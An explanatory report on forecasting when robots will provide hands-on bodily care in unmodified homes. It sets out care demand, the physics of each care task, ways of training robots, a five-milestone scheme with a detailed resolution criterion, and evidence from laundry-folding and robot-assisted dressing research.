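# Forecasting when robots will manage dexterous bodily care in ordinary homes

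## What bodily care at home requires of a robot

Bodily care means washing, dressing, toileting, feeding and lifting a person. Lifting covers every move between bed, chair, toilet and bath, which care workers call a transfer. Relatives do much of this work unpaid and paid aides do much of the rest, often in the person's own home. Robots can do parts of it, mostly in laboratories and care institutions, but none does the whole job alone.

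It is difficult to estimate when a robot could provide bodily care at home because the job can be defined in several ways. Under the strict definition, the robot looks after a dependent person in an unprepared home with no human carer present. This is the fourth of five milestones between a first laboratory demonstration and wide use. Whether a new result brings that milestone closer depends on which parts of the work it covers.

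### The activities of daily living

Care professionals measure dependence with the activities of daily living, a standard list of basic self-care tasks. Sidney Katz and colleagues published the best-known version in 1963, with six items: bathing, dressing, toileting, moving in and out of bed or a chair, continence, and feeding. An assessor marks the person as independent or dependent on each, and the count gives a rough measure of how much help the person needs. Official statistics are similar. The OECD (2025) counts help with eating, washing and dressing as personal care, separate from help with "instrumental" activities such as cooking, shopping and managing money.

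That distinction is useful when reading news about home robots. A robot that folds laundry or clears a table is doing an instrumental task. Unlike toileting, such tasks can usually wait until a relative visits, and a mistake might only break a plate.

### How many people need help, and how many carers are missing

About 142 million older people worldwide cannot meet their basic needs independently, according to a 2020 estimate in *Long-term care* from the World Health Organization (WHO). This figure is best read as an order of magnitude because, as the WHO acknowledges in *Providing access to long-term care for older people*, global data on need and unmet need do not exist.

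PAHO (2026), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, estimates that 14.4% of people aged 65 and over in Latin America and the Caribbean need long-term care, about 8 million people. For the European Union, WHO/Europe's *Partnering with the EU to strengthen long-term care systems* gives about 31 million people with care needs in 2019, rising to 35 million in 2030 and 38 million in 2050. The share of people who need care at some point in old age is much higher. According to the Decade of Healthy Ageing, a United Nations programme, roughly two in three people who reach older age will probably need help with things like eating, moving around or bathing. Many of them will need help with only one or two tasks, and none of these figures shows how many people cannot stand.

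Carer shortages are harder to count, and countries count them differently. England counts empty posts, and had about 96,000 on any given day in 2025/26, or 6.2% of all posts (National Health Executive, *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges persist*). That is the lowest rate in ten years but still around three times the rate in the wider economy. Skills for Care, which collects the data, expects England to need another 410,000 posts by 2040. Part of the problem is the quality of the jobs. Care worker turnover falls from 34.3% to 15.3% where employers combine competitive pay, guaranteed hours, training, qualifications and full-time work (Eichler, 2026, *Social care vacancies fall to lowest level in a decade*).

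Japan's government expects to need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040, for a total of 2.72 million, according to the Digital Agency's *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings*. The workforce then fell by 28,000 to 2.126 million in fiscal 2023, its first drop since 2000 (The Japan News, *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million*, 2025), which widened the gap to nearly 600,000. In a union survey covered by The Japan Times (2025), 89.4% of facility managers had turned down at least one request for home care in about a year because they lacked staff.

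HRSA, the federal health workforce agency, projects in *Long-Term Services and Support* (2025) that US demand for long-term care workers will grow 40% between 2023 and 2038, from 2.35 million to 3.29 million full-time equivalents. The agency does not project supply, because people enter and leave the work easily and families do so much of it unpaid. Aides earned a low median wage of $16.78 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. The bureau still expects 847,300 new aide jobs between 2025 and 2035, as Axios reported in *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), though in *Employment Projections* (2026) its statisticians suggest focusing on the direction and relative size of such changes rather than the exact values. In an Urban Institute survey from December 2025, 7.7% of older adults with disabilities said they had gone without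 personal care they needed at some point in the past year, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *Urban Institute* (2026).

These figures explain why governments and companies want care robots. They are weak evidence about when the robots will work.

### One morning's care

A woman of eighty-four might weigh 60 kilograms, be unable to stand, and have a weak left arm after a stroke. Each morning a carer would get her out of bed and onto the toilet, then wash, dry and dress her and help her eat breakfast.

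When a woman being cared for in bed is under a duvet, the carer has to find her limbs. An arm may be trapped under her side, or a foot caught in the sheet. A human carer asks her where her arm is, folds the duvet back and feels for it. A robot that relied on cameras alone would have to infer the arm's position from the shape of the bedding, or uncover her and look.

Carers usually use a hoist, a small crane with a fabric sling, to lift someone who cannot stand. The carer rolls the person onto one side, tucks the folded sling behind them, rolls them back, pulls the rest through, hooks on the straps, raises them and steers them to the toilet. The hoist bears the person's weight, but the carer rolls them by hand, pushing on a shoulder and a hip that may be brittle.

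A robot that lifted her in its own arms would need no sling, but it would have to be heavy enough not to tip forward. If her 60 kilograms act half a metre in front of the robot's front wheels, and the robot's own weight acts a quarter of a metre behind them, the robot must weigh more than 120 kilograms (60 × 0.5 / 0.25), before any margin for sudden movement. A machine that heavy is hard to fit into a small bathroom and dangerous if it falls. Hoists avoid tipping with long legs that slide under the bed, so they need space there.

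A robot must also hold a person with the right amount of force. In *护工不是人*, the Chinese technology commentators 脑极体 (2026) ask how much force a machine weighing tens of kilograms should use on an old person with osteoporosis, and what it should do if the person gets frightened and struggles. Materials may be part of the answer. Allison Okamura, a Stanford roboticist who works on care robots, told the Hoover Institution that a robot helping someone out of bed needs a softer interface to the body than factory machines have. Combining enough softness and enough strength in one machine is still a research problem, according to Okamura.

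At the toilet, the carer moves the woman's nightclothes out of the way, settles her so that she doesn't slide, and cleans her afterwards. The cleaning is probably the hardest part of the morning to automate, because her own body blocks the view, her skin is delicate, and a poor job leads to soreness or infection. It is also the step where many people would most like to do without a human carer. Okamura thinks many older people do not want their children or another carer to help them in the bath or on the toilet, and might accept a machine more readily. A robot would lose some of that advantage if a stranger were watching through its cameras.

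Washing means rubbing a wet cloth over skin hard enough to lift dirt but gently enough to do no damage, often with one hand while the other holds up an arm. The safe force depends on the contact area. Five newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, exerts a pressure of 50 kilopascals through one square centimetre of fingertip but 0.5 kilopascals across a hundred square centimetres of palm. Sideways drag can also tear fragile skin at a pressure that would be harmless straight on. So the robot has to measure where it is touching the person, over what area, how hard and in which direction. Drying takes the same control and has to be thorough, because skin breaks down if the folds stay damp. While washing and drying, a good carer also checks the person's heels and the base of the spine for red patches, the early sign of pressure sores.

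To dress a person with one weak arm, the carer starts with that arm, reaching up through the sleeve to take the person's hand and drawing the cloth over it. The carer then brings the garment round the person's back and dresses the strong arm. The sleeve hides the weak arm just when its position matters. A thumb can catch in the cuff, and a shoulder that is stiff after a stroke may hurt at an angle that was fine a week earlier.

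Feeding her breakfast takes the least force but carries a risk of choking. The carer sits her upright, offers a small mouthful, waits for the swallow, and watches for a cough or a turned head before offering another.

At every step, the person receiving care may say no, or show pain without speaking, by stiffening an arm or grimacing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that aides also work with people whose cognitive impairments lead to difficult or violent behaviour, and each client has preferences that take time to learn. Someone with dementia may refuse a wash they agreed to ten minutes earlier.

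The standard safety response in industrial robotics is to stop. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives the example of a workplace robot arm that stops very quickly when it detects a person close by. If a care robot stops while lifting someone from bed to chair, it leaves them suspended partway. It needs a safe way to finish or reverse every movement it starts, and with no carer in the house it can't count on anyone to take over.

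### What makes a home unstructured

An unstructured home is one that nobody has rearranged or equipped for the robot. Each has its own layout, clutter, furniture and bathroom. The bed may be a soft double pushed against a wall, so that a carer can reach the person in it from only one side. There may be a rug that snags wheels, a step into the shower, or a dog. The Stanford review charts workplaces by how much dexterity and safety they demand of humanoid robots, and it puts eldercare and home service among the most demanding. The chart is adapted from one by Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, and is based on judgement rather than measurements, but it is hard to dispute.

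Homes are harder for robots than care institutions. Institutions have fairly uniform bed sizes, clearer procedures and trained staff on hand, as 脑极体 points out, whereas furniture, floors and light differ from home to home. A home also changes from day to day, so the bed may not be where it was yesterday.

One way round this is to change the home. Okamura expects some machines to be permanent fixtures with a single job, such as helping someone off a toilet seat. A fixture like that could be very useful, but its success would be poor evidence about how robots will perform in unmodified homes, because it removes the variation they would face there.

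### How a robot comes by its movements

A mechanism's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. A loose object in space has six, three of position and three of rotation. A robot arm therefore needs at least six joints to bring its hand to any position and angle within reach. With seven degrees of freedom, like the human arm, it can also move its elbow while its hand stays still, which helps when reaching around a body. A simple two-finger gripper adds one degree of freedom, and a hand modelled on the human one can add about twenty.

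Six numbers describe a cup's position and orientation, but a towel needs many more because it is deformable, meaning it changes shape when handled. Even a crude model of a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500 numbers, three for each point, and the towel's next shape depends on friction and how wet it is. Most of what a robot would touch that morning is deformable, including cloth, sponges and skin.

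A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Today it is usually a trained neural network. The policy π takes an observation o (camera images, joint angles, perhaps touch readings) and returns an action a, such as a small change in each joint's angle, which is written a = π(o). The robot repeats this many times a second. There are two common ways to train a policy.

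One way to train a robot is to have it copy human demonstrations. An operator performs the task through the robot, usually by controlling it remotely (teleoperation). A computer records what the robot observes and what the operator does, and a neural network is trained to choose actions close to the operator's for each recorded observation. The known weakness is that errors compound. If the network slips with a small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers once it leaves the demonstrated path, the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. With 1,000 steps and a slip probability of 1 in 10,000 at each, that is 50 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the network could correct each slip immediately. This is why engineers also record demonstrations of recovery from mistakes, and why long tasks are much harder than short ones.

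Demonstrations are also slow to collect. According to Stanford University, the largest robot datasets held about a million episodes (each the full record of one attempt at a task) by the end of 2025, while language models train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since one episode contains many observations and actions. Demonstrations of bodily care are harder still to collect, because each one needs a volunteer or patient willing to be washed or lifted by someone operating a machine.

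The finished service can also use teleoperation, with a remote worker steering the robot through the whole task or just the hard parts. Okamura doubts that one operator per robot could work at the scale ageing societies need, and imagines one person supervising a group of robots instead.

The other route is trial and error in simulation, a form of reinforcement learning. The engineer writes a reward, a score for each moment of the task, and the computer runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel, adjusting the policy to raise the total score. Simulated falls do no damage. The engineer then moves the policy to the real robot, where it often does worse because the simulator had friction, contact or lighting slightly wrong. A common remedy is to vary those quantities at random during training, so that the real values fall within the range the policy was trained on. Researchers at Stanford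 University caution that simulations tend to favour situations their makers prepared for, and that they stay reliable only when calibrated with extensive real-world data.

That is a serious limit for care. Companies cannot let a robot fail ten thousand times on real people, as 脑极体 observes, so practice in simulation is attractive. But the simulator would need a realistic model of a person, including soft tissue, stiff joints and flinching, and engineers would need a reward that reflects the person's comfort.

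Developers often combine the two methods, and many now start from a robot foundation model, a policy pretrained on large and varied data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. They want the policy to generalise, which means succeeding with people, objects or homes absent from its training. For the woman in this example, a policy that generalised could get a sleeve over her shoulder without hurting her, even though it was trained on other people's shoulders.

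## Stating the question so that it can be settled

"When will robots manage bodily care?" has several possible answers, some already in the past, depending on what counts as success. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a "caregiver robot" that enters a New Hampshire living room several times a day to remind a man with dementia to eat and drink and to play exercise videos, but gives no hands-on care. In a laboratory, a humanoid robot has lifted a mannequin from a bed into a wheelchair without human help. A robot that keeps a paralysed person clean, dressed and fed in an ordinary flat for months could be decades away.

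Even simpler questions can be ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a Waymo driverless taxi, events that would come months apart. The forecasting website Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking the wording with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. If it fails, Metaculus suggests replacing it with a series of specific questions.

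### Five milestones

For bodily care, a sensible series is:

- M1: a laboratory demonstration on a mannequin or healthy volunteer.
- M2: a trial with people who need care, with staff present.
- M3: a trial in people's homes, with a carer in the room ready to step in.
- M4: care in unfamiliar homes without a human carer.
- M5: wide use, meaning that in at least one large country robots do the bodily care of one in ten dependent people living at home.

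*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, grades robots on a similar five-step scale, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". Its steps mostly track how reliable and how commercial a robot is, while M1 to M5 track who is being cared for and who is there to catch mistakes. Those matter more in bodily care, where a mistake can break a hip.

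M4 is the stage to forecast because that is when a robot starts to replace a carer's time. Up to M3, a carer still has to be there. M5 depends heavily on prices, insurers and factories. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives separate dates for such stages for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home. His earliest dates are 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

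Different tasks can be at different milestones. Bodily care as a whole reaches M4 only when all five tasks do, so its date is that of the slowest task. If each task had an independent 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all five were ready would be about 3% (0.5⁵). The tasks share a lot of technology, so they aren't independent, and the true figure would be between 3% and 50%. Even so, a date forecast for one task can't be assumed to hold for all five.

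### A resolution criterion for M4

Forecasters call the written test that settles a question its resolution criterion. Here is one for M4. The date of M4 is the day on which a robot system of one fixed design finishes a trial that meets these conditions:

1. The system washes the whole body (including the face, groin, skin folds and feet), dresses and undresses the person, gets them on and off the toilet and cleans them, feeds them if they need it, and moves them between bed, chair, toilet and bath or shower.
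2. The evaluators pick 50 homes that supplied none of the system's training data. Installers get one day in each and may bring equipment, but may not alter the building or remove furniture. The system must succeed in at least 45 homes.
3. In each home it does all the bodily care, day and night, for 90 days in a row.
4. Every participant is an adult who needs hands-on help with washing, dressing, toileting and lifting. At least 25 cannot stand, 15 need feeding, 15 have dementia and ten weigh more than 90 kilograms. One person can count towards several of these.
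5. Nobody in the home helps with the care or stands by during it. A human may come out to finish a task or rescue someone at most three times in the 90 days.
6. Remote staff may talk to the person and choose between actions the system proposes, for up to 5% of the time it spends on care. They may not steer it, and an emergency takeover counts as a call-out.
7. The system causes serious injuries no more often than trained human carers do with similar people.
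8. An independent organisation audits the trial, with access to every log and remote session, and publishes the results.

The numbers are choices, and other forecasters could reasonably pick different ones. What matters is knowing which way the date moves when they do.

#### Tasks and bodies

The criterion lists body parts because research on "bathing" can leave out the ones that matter most. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31, who sat upright on a stool, and then used the recordings to have a robot hand wash a mannequin. The recordings leave out the chest and pelvis because of ethics-board restrictions, and the hands because they were hard to track. These omissions are reasonable in research, but a robot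 that learned only from the recordings would not clean the groin. Dropping toileting from the criterion would probably bring the forecast date forward more than dropping any other task.

Mannequins cause a similar problem. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot AIREC lifted a mannequin, 155 centimetres tall and weighing 15 kilograms, into a wheelchair. The room was a replica bedroom with an adjustable hospital bed, the robot replayed movements computed in simulation, and some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50-kilogram person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder motor, and AIREC's motors are rated for 220. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 put the words for "old person" in quotation marks in its headline, *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), and explained further down that it was a mannequin.

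According to Miller and colleagues, Japanese robots lifted real people from bed to chair between 2006 and 2015, but a carer did part of the work, such as lifting the legs. The first robot to lift a person out of bed could therefore be a machine from that period or one that nobody has built yet, depending on whether the question allows a helper.

This is why M4 has to include people who cannot stand, people who are heavy and people with dementia. If it could be met by caring only for light, cooperative people with clear minds, it would probably be met several years sooner. Stronger motors would close some of that gap, but they wouldn't help with someone who refuses a wash halfway through.

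#### Homes and time

A trial in 50 homes is enough to expose a robot that works in only some homes. Suppose a robot fails in one home in five. By luck, it would still succeed in at least nine homes in a 10-home trial 38% of the time, but in at least 45 homes in a 50-home trial only 5% of the time. That size is also practical, since People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a Wuhan company plans to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households for a free trial of chores.

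The evaluators choose the homes because a developer would tend to choose easy ones. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can generalise unless its makers have explicitly shown that it can. Letting the developer pick ten tidy homes would probably bring the date forward by a few years.

A ninety-day trial is long enough for the person to catch a cold, a relative to move the bed, and parts to wear out. Some very dependent people will die or go into hospital during the trial for unrelated reasons, and the evaluators should replace those homes instead of counting them as failures. Robots would pass a one-week trial sooner, perhaps by a year or two, but choosing easier homes or people whose bodies are easier to care for would bring the date forward more.

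The limit on call-outs is much stricter than the usual standard for chores. *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, allows the robot to fail at 5% of designated chores and take five times as long as a person. At a 5% failure rate, someone who uses the toilet six times a day would be stranded about every three days.

#### Carers in the room and carers on a screen

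Many dependent people live with a husband or wife who is also old. The criterion allows the spouse to be at home, but not to steady an elbow, pass the towel or wait by the stop button. A forecaster who allowed this kind of help would be asking a question closer to M3, and should expect a date perhaps five years earlier.

Remote help is harder to police because nobody in the room can see it. The robot maker 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. 1X offers owners a remote "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it doesn't know (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). DroneXL (2025) reported that every task needed a remote operator when the Wall Street Journal tried NEO. 1X has been open about using operators, but Notebookcheck found that it had not specified which functions would work without one at launch.

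Driverless taxis show how much allowing remote help can change a date. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as what people expected, because remote staff help the cars when they get into difficulty. If his prediction holds for cars without remote help, allowing that help moves the date forward by at least seven years.

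There is also a practical reason to limit remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff a spike of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests backed up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Demand for care peaks in a similar way every morning. If a robot spends three hours a day on care, the 5% limit allows nine minutes of remote attention, so in principle one worker could cover twenty robots, but not if all twenty people want to get up at eight o'clock.

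Letting a human operator steer the robot without limit would probably bring the date forward more than any other change to the trial, perhaps by a decade. The operator's judgement would replace the robot's policy, leaving mostly hardware problems of strength, touch and safe contact. The service would be useful, but a person would still be providing the care.

#### Harm and who checks

Human carers also drop people and tear skin, so a standard of no injuries might never be met. A looser standard, such as "safe enough to sell", could be interpreted in many ways. Serious injuries are rare enough that observing 50 homes for 90 days, or 4,500 days of care, may not show whether the robot is as safe as human carers. The evaluators may also need records from other homes.

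Manifold's household-robot question leaves the result to its creator's discretion. Metaculus doesn't allow this, and asks for criteria that leave little room for argument. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a dispute over a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Nobody had defined "regularly" or "restaurant", and the two sides needed an arbiter at the end of 2021.

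Requiring an independent audit creates a different problem, which *Best practices for question writing* calls a trivial pathway. Its example is a question about when software will play Angry Birds better than any human. So few people were working on this that the answer depended much more on whether anyone would try than on how hard the game was. M4 could have the same problem if robots were good enough for years before anyone paid for a 50-home trial. To reduce this risk, the auditors can use service records from at least 500 ordinary customers' homes, judged by the same conditions, if no such trial exists. Even so, the recorded date will probably be at least a year later than the true one.

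### Sales and labels

NEO also shows why a sale is a poor sign of capability. A question about when people could buy a humanoid for the home would have resolved in 2025, while operators were still doing the chores. Requiring a sale can also make a question resolve too late. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) asks when the general public will be able to buy a robot that can change a baby's nappy unassisted. A company might have such a robot but keep it off the market for fear of lawsuits. For M4 it doesn't matter whether the system is on sale, rented out or still a prototype.

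Loose labels make a question even harder to settle. Manifold's *Will there be a robot caregiver* asks whether a robot will be able to "take care of" a person over 80 without assistance by the end of 2040. One user replied that their grandmother had lived alone on her farm into her nineties, so she might have qualified with a robot vacuum cleaner. The question's creator then explained that the robot should help like a live-in nurse, which calls for a different forecast.

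### One robot or several machines

Suppose a family buys a motorised hoist, a washing capsule (a tub that cleans the person lying in it) and a feeding arm. It isn't obvious whether this should count as robots managing dexterous bodily care.

The person being cared for needs to be clean, dressed and fed, and may not mind how many machines that takes. *How robots could help bridge the elder care gap*, published in The Conversation in 2017, argued that small specialised devices are easier to design and that families can add them as needs change. Requiring a single human-shaped robot would make the question depend on a guess about which design will win. *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, another Manifold question, accepts only humanoids, which makes sense for a question about the humanoid market but would be a fault in one about care.

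On the other side, Miller and colleagues argue that improvements in a general robot's sensing and control carry over to many care tasks, and that the robot can go with the person beyond the bedside. Brooks expects single-purpose machines to clutter old people's houses, and his own prediction is about help with several tasks "rather than just a point solution".

The more serious problem is that someone still has to fit the hoist's sling, undress the person, settle them in the capsule, and dry and dress them afterwards. The carer could therefore have to make nearly as many visits as before, even if all three devices worked very well.

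A set of machines should probably count if it meets every condition, including the transitions between tasks. Whatever the installers bring in their one day is part of the system, and the home otherwise stays as it was. A capsule that needs a rebuilt bathroom would therefore not qualify, but a general robot that uses an ordinary hoist would. That seems right, because the hoist would carry the weight that AIREC's shoulders can't.

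This probably brings the date forward by a few years compared with requiring one robot to do everything with its own arms. Allowing adapted homes as well, with ceiling rails and a new wet room, might bring it forward by a further decade, because adapted homes vary less. Someone planning for the shortage of carers may care more about that version, which needs its own forecast.

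## Evidence from cloth handling and dressing

Robots can now fold laundry in homes they have never worked in before, but the evidence that they can dress people is much weaker. Every dressing result below is a laboratory demonstration (M1), and most involve a single sleeve on a volunteer's arm.

### Why cloth is hard

Cloth can take a vast number of shapes, and a robot usually sees only part of it. A shirt dropped on a table hides most of its own surface, so the robot has to infer whether a visible edge is the hem or a crease. In dressing, the sleeve also hides the arm.

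Cloth is slow to simulate, which makes it harder for robots to practice on so many shapes in simulation. A simulator represents a coat as a mesh of connected points and calculates where each point goes over a series of short time steps. If the steps are long, the forces change so much within each one that a simple simulator becomes unstable. Simulators usually avoid this by using the forces at the end of each step, which requires solving a large set of equations every time. *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) reports that a standard method of this kind, using steps of a thousandth of a second, took 110 seconds to compute one second of a 6,121-point coat hanging freely.

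Their own method takes longer steps and needed about 0.3 seconds. It is somewhat less accurate because the simulated cloth loses energy too fast and settles sooner than it should. When they simulated laying the coat on a table, the same calculation took about 6 seconds because each point of contact adds computation. For dressing, they reduced the mesh to about 1,800 points, which let the simulation run faster than real time. The method still does a poor job of simulating cloth that touches itself, such as a bunched-up sleeve.

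Simulators are even worse at modelling the forces between cloth and skin, so Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, trained a dressing policy in simulation without force readings. They also kept the simulated person's arms still, because the cloth became unstable when an arm moved. Real people move their arms, and a slight bend of the elbow can snag a sleeve without any change visible to the camera. A force sensor in the robot's arm can detect the extra pull.

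General progress in AI also seems to help less with cloth than with other objects. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) tested AI models as robot controllers on 500 simulated tasks. The four best models succeeded on 77% of tasks that involved passing an object from one hand to the other and 68% of pick-and-place tasks, but only 36% of cloth tasks. Top-tier models beat mid-tier ones by 35 to 38 percentage points on assembly, tool use and pick-and-place, but by only 3 points on cloth. All four of the best models failed to fold a towel in half. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it. The simulated cloth may explain some of the gap between cloth and other tasks, and these are general-purpose models that were not trained specifically to fold.

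### Laundry folding

Policies trained on folding do much better. Rivière and Denain collected the main results up to February 2026. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot foundation models, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots could fold a button-up shirt only if someone had already buttoned it. DYNA Robotics, another American company, had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with 99.4% success (about five failures). In commercial use, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

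Napkins and towels for commercial clients are much more uniform than a family's washing. Physical Intelligence's robot also got slower relative to a person as items got harder, taking about five times as long on towels, at least ten times as long on jeans, and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain graded laundry folding "validated in lab", the middle of their five grades.

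In July 2026 the Californian start-up Sunday Robotics announced that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%, including garments it had not trained on, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). That autumn Sunday put Memo into 20 homes chosen from its waiting list, without extra training for each home. Over several weeks the robots did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments without a hardware failure, according to 周's *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (2026). Remote operators took part for 0.2% of the working time.

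This is probably the strongest folding result so far, but it measures time without an operator, not success rate. A robot that folds a shirt badly by itself still scores 100% for that shirt. If each garment takes two minutes, 1,860 garments take 62 hours, and the 0.2% of that time with an operator is about seven minutes. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes, so there would have been at least three interventions.

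Sunday concentrated on one chore, while the American robot maker Figure tested a wider mix in September 2026, including folding towels and making beds. Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) across 30 unfamiliar homes, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still counts folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks for robots.

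Folding is easier than it looks, partly because mistakes rarely matter. In *FoldNet++* (2026), most failures with real T-shirts were temporary, such as gripping the shirt in a poor place before shaking it out. The policy responds to the current camera image, so the robot can try again and, with enough time, usually get the shirt back to a normal state.

The other feature is that training data is easy to collect. *DeMaVLA* (2026) used 37 hours of robot data, 21.9 of them on shirts, to teach one policy to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. Sunday also lets its robots practise on their own at a test site, where they improve by correcting their own errors. Neither feature carries over well to dressing.

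### How a robot puts on a sleeve

Hao and colleagues cite a 2016 American study in which 92% of nursing-home residents and people receiving care at home needed help with dressing. Most research on robot-assisted dressing starts with pulling a sleeve onto a person's arm.

The system in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) follows the usual sequence. A person sits beside the robot and asks a chatbot for help. A camera and a tracking device locate the garment and estimate the positions of the person's left hand, wrist, elbow and shoulder. The robot pulls the sleeve past those points in turn, adjusting its path as the camera and force readings change, and the person can tell it to slow down or stop. It then holds the garment open for the right arm, which is usually the stronger one. Human carers use the same order when dressing someone after a stroke.

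#### Finding the arm

Many older systems recorded the arm's position before they started and relied on the person keeping still, so they failed as soon as the arm moved under the cloth. Hao and colleagues used a policy that acts on only the visible part of the arm. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict where the arm is heading from its last 20 recorded positions. Their program also detects whether the person is passively following the coat or moving on purpose, because the two cases need different predictions.

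#### Pulling the sleeve

Progress in pulling a sleeve onto an arm can be described as a number that is 0 when the armhole is at the hand, 1 at the elbow and 2 at the shoulder. The elbow is the hard part because the robot has to change the direction of its pull there. If it turns too early, the sleeve stays on the forearm. If the arm drops while the sleeve is passing the elbow, the cloth can catch under the elbow.

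#### Limiting the force

Hao and colleagues included force in the reward that trains the policy. For a pull of f newtons, the penalty is

r_force = −min(1, f/8)²

so a pull of 4 newtons costs 0.25 and anything from 8 newtons upwards costs 1. The full reward is the progress score plus 0.1 × r_force, which means that progress counts for much more than gentleness. A separate rule ends the attempt if the force passes 18 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.8 kilograms.

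The sensors measure the total pull at the gripper but not where the cloth is pressing, so a harmless pull spread over the upper arm gives the same reading as an equal pull on a thumb caught in the cuff.

#### Following a moving arm

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, used a diffusion policy. It starts from random movements and removes the randomness in steps, until what remains resembles the movements in its training demonstrations. Planning the next few movements this way takes just under 50 milliseconds. Between plans, a faster routine tracks the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve, works out how that patch has moved and turned, and shifts the planned gripper position to match:

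d′ = T^λ d

Here d is the planned position, T is the estimated movement of the arm, and λ is a number no greater than 1 that limits the correction so that the gripper doesn't jerk.

To find the right patch, the program distinguishes skin from wrinkled cloth by simulating heat spreading along the arm from the shoulder. Each point on the skin gets a value that falls smoothly with distance from the shoulder, and the program rejects points that break this pattern.

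### What happened in the trials

Research on robot dressing goes back at least to 2011, when Tamei and colleagues worked on T-shirts with a two-armed robot. Most later studies used loose clothing, often hospital gowns, which open at the back and so go on easily from the front. Many stopped after the first sleeve. Recent trials use ordinary clothes and let people move, so their scores can be lower than older ones even though the robots are better.

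#### A moving arm, with force sensing

Hao and colleagues first trained their policy in simulation. They then improved it with 192 dressing attempts on eight volunteers in their twenties, adding force readings to the camera images. They scored progress in those attempts by having an AI model compare pairs of photographs and pick the one in which the jacket was further on.

Researchers tested the new dressing policy on 12 people aged 21 to 39, in 264 trials. Each person had 14 trials with the new policy and a total of eight with two older ones. The garments were new to the policy and had long, narrow sleeves that did not stretch. During dressing, the volunteers waved, used a phone, scratched their heads or moved as they liked. In its 168 trials, the new policy covered an average of 85% of the arm's length and 74% of the upper arm. On an upper arm 28 centimetres long, that leaves the sleeve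 about 7 centimetres short of the shoulder.

The robot did worst when volunteers lowered their arms. It covered only 40% of the upper arm. The garment hid the arm almost completely, and some volunteers pulled down hard on the sleeve. This is worrying because a weak or tired person's arm will often sink. Volunteers in the earlier training sessions, all under 30, also complained of tired arms.

#### Tight clothes, with two robot arms

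A gripper moves nearby cloth more than distant cloth, so one side of a tight armhole can reach the shoulder while the other side lags and sticks. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Bimanual Robot-Assisted Dressing*, put a robot arm on each side of the person's arm to pull both sides of the armhole at the same time. Their tight shirt had an armhole 45 centimetres round, on an arm 30 centimetres round. The robots learned from eight human demonstrations with the elbow at different angles.

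Over 12 tests, the two robot arms covered an average of 93% of the upper arm. A single robot arm covered 59%, and in one of its tests the garment fell off. This comparison probably understates what one arm can do, because the single arm followed one half of a movement designed for two. It covered only 64% even with a loose vest, although earlier studies had found that one arm can usually handle loose clothes. The result for two arms is more useful, but it seems to come from a single volunteer, who kept still and already had a hand through the sleeve.

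#### A moving arm, without force sensing

Sun and colleagues tested seven methods on nine people in 252 trials, 36 per method. The robot learned from 210 demonstrations on people who kept their arms still, then had to dress people whose arms moved. The new method covered 88% of the arm on average.

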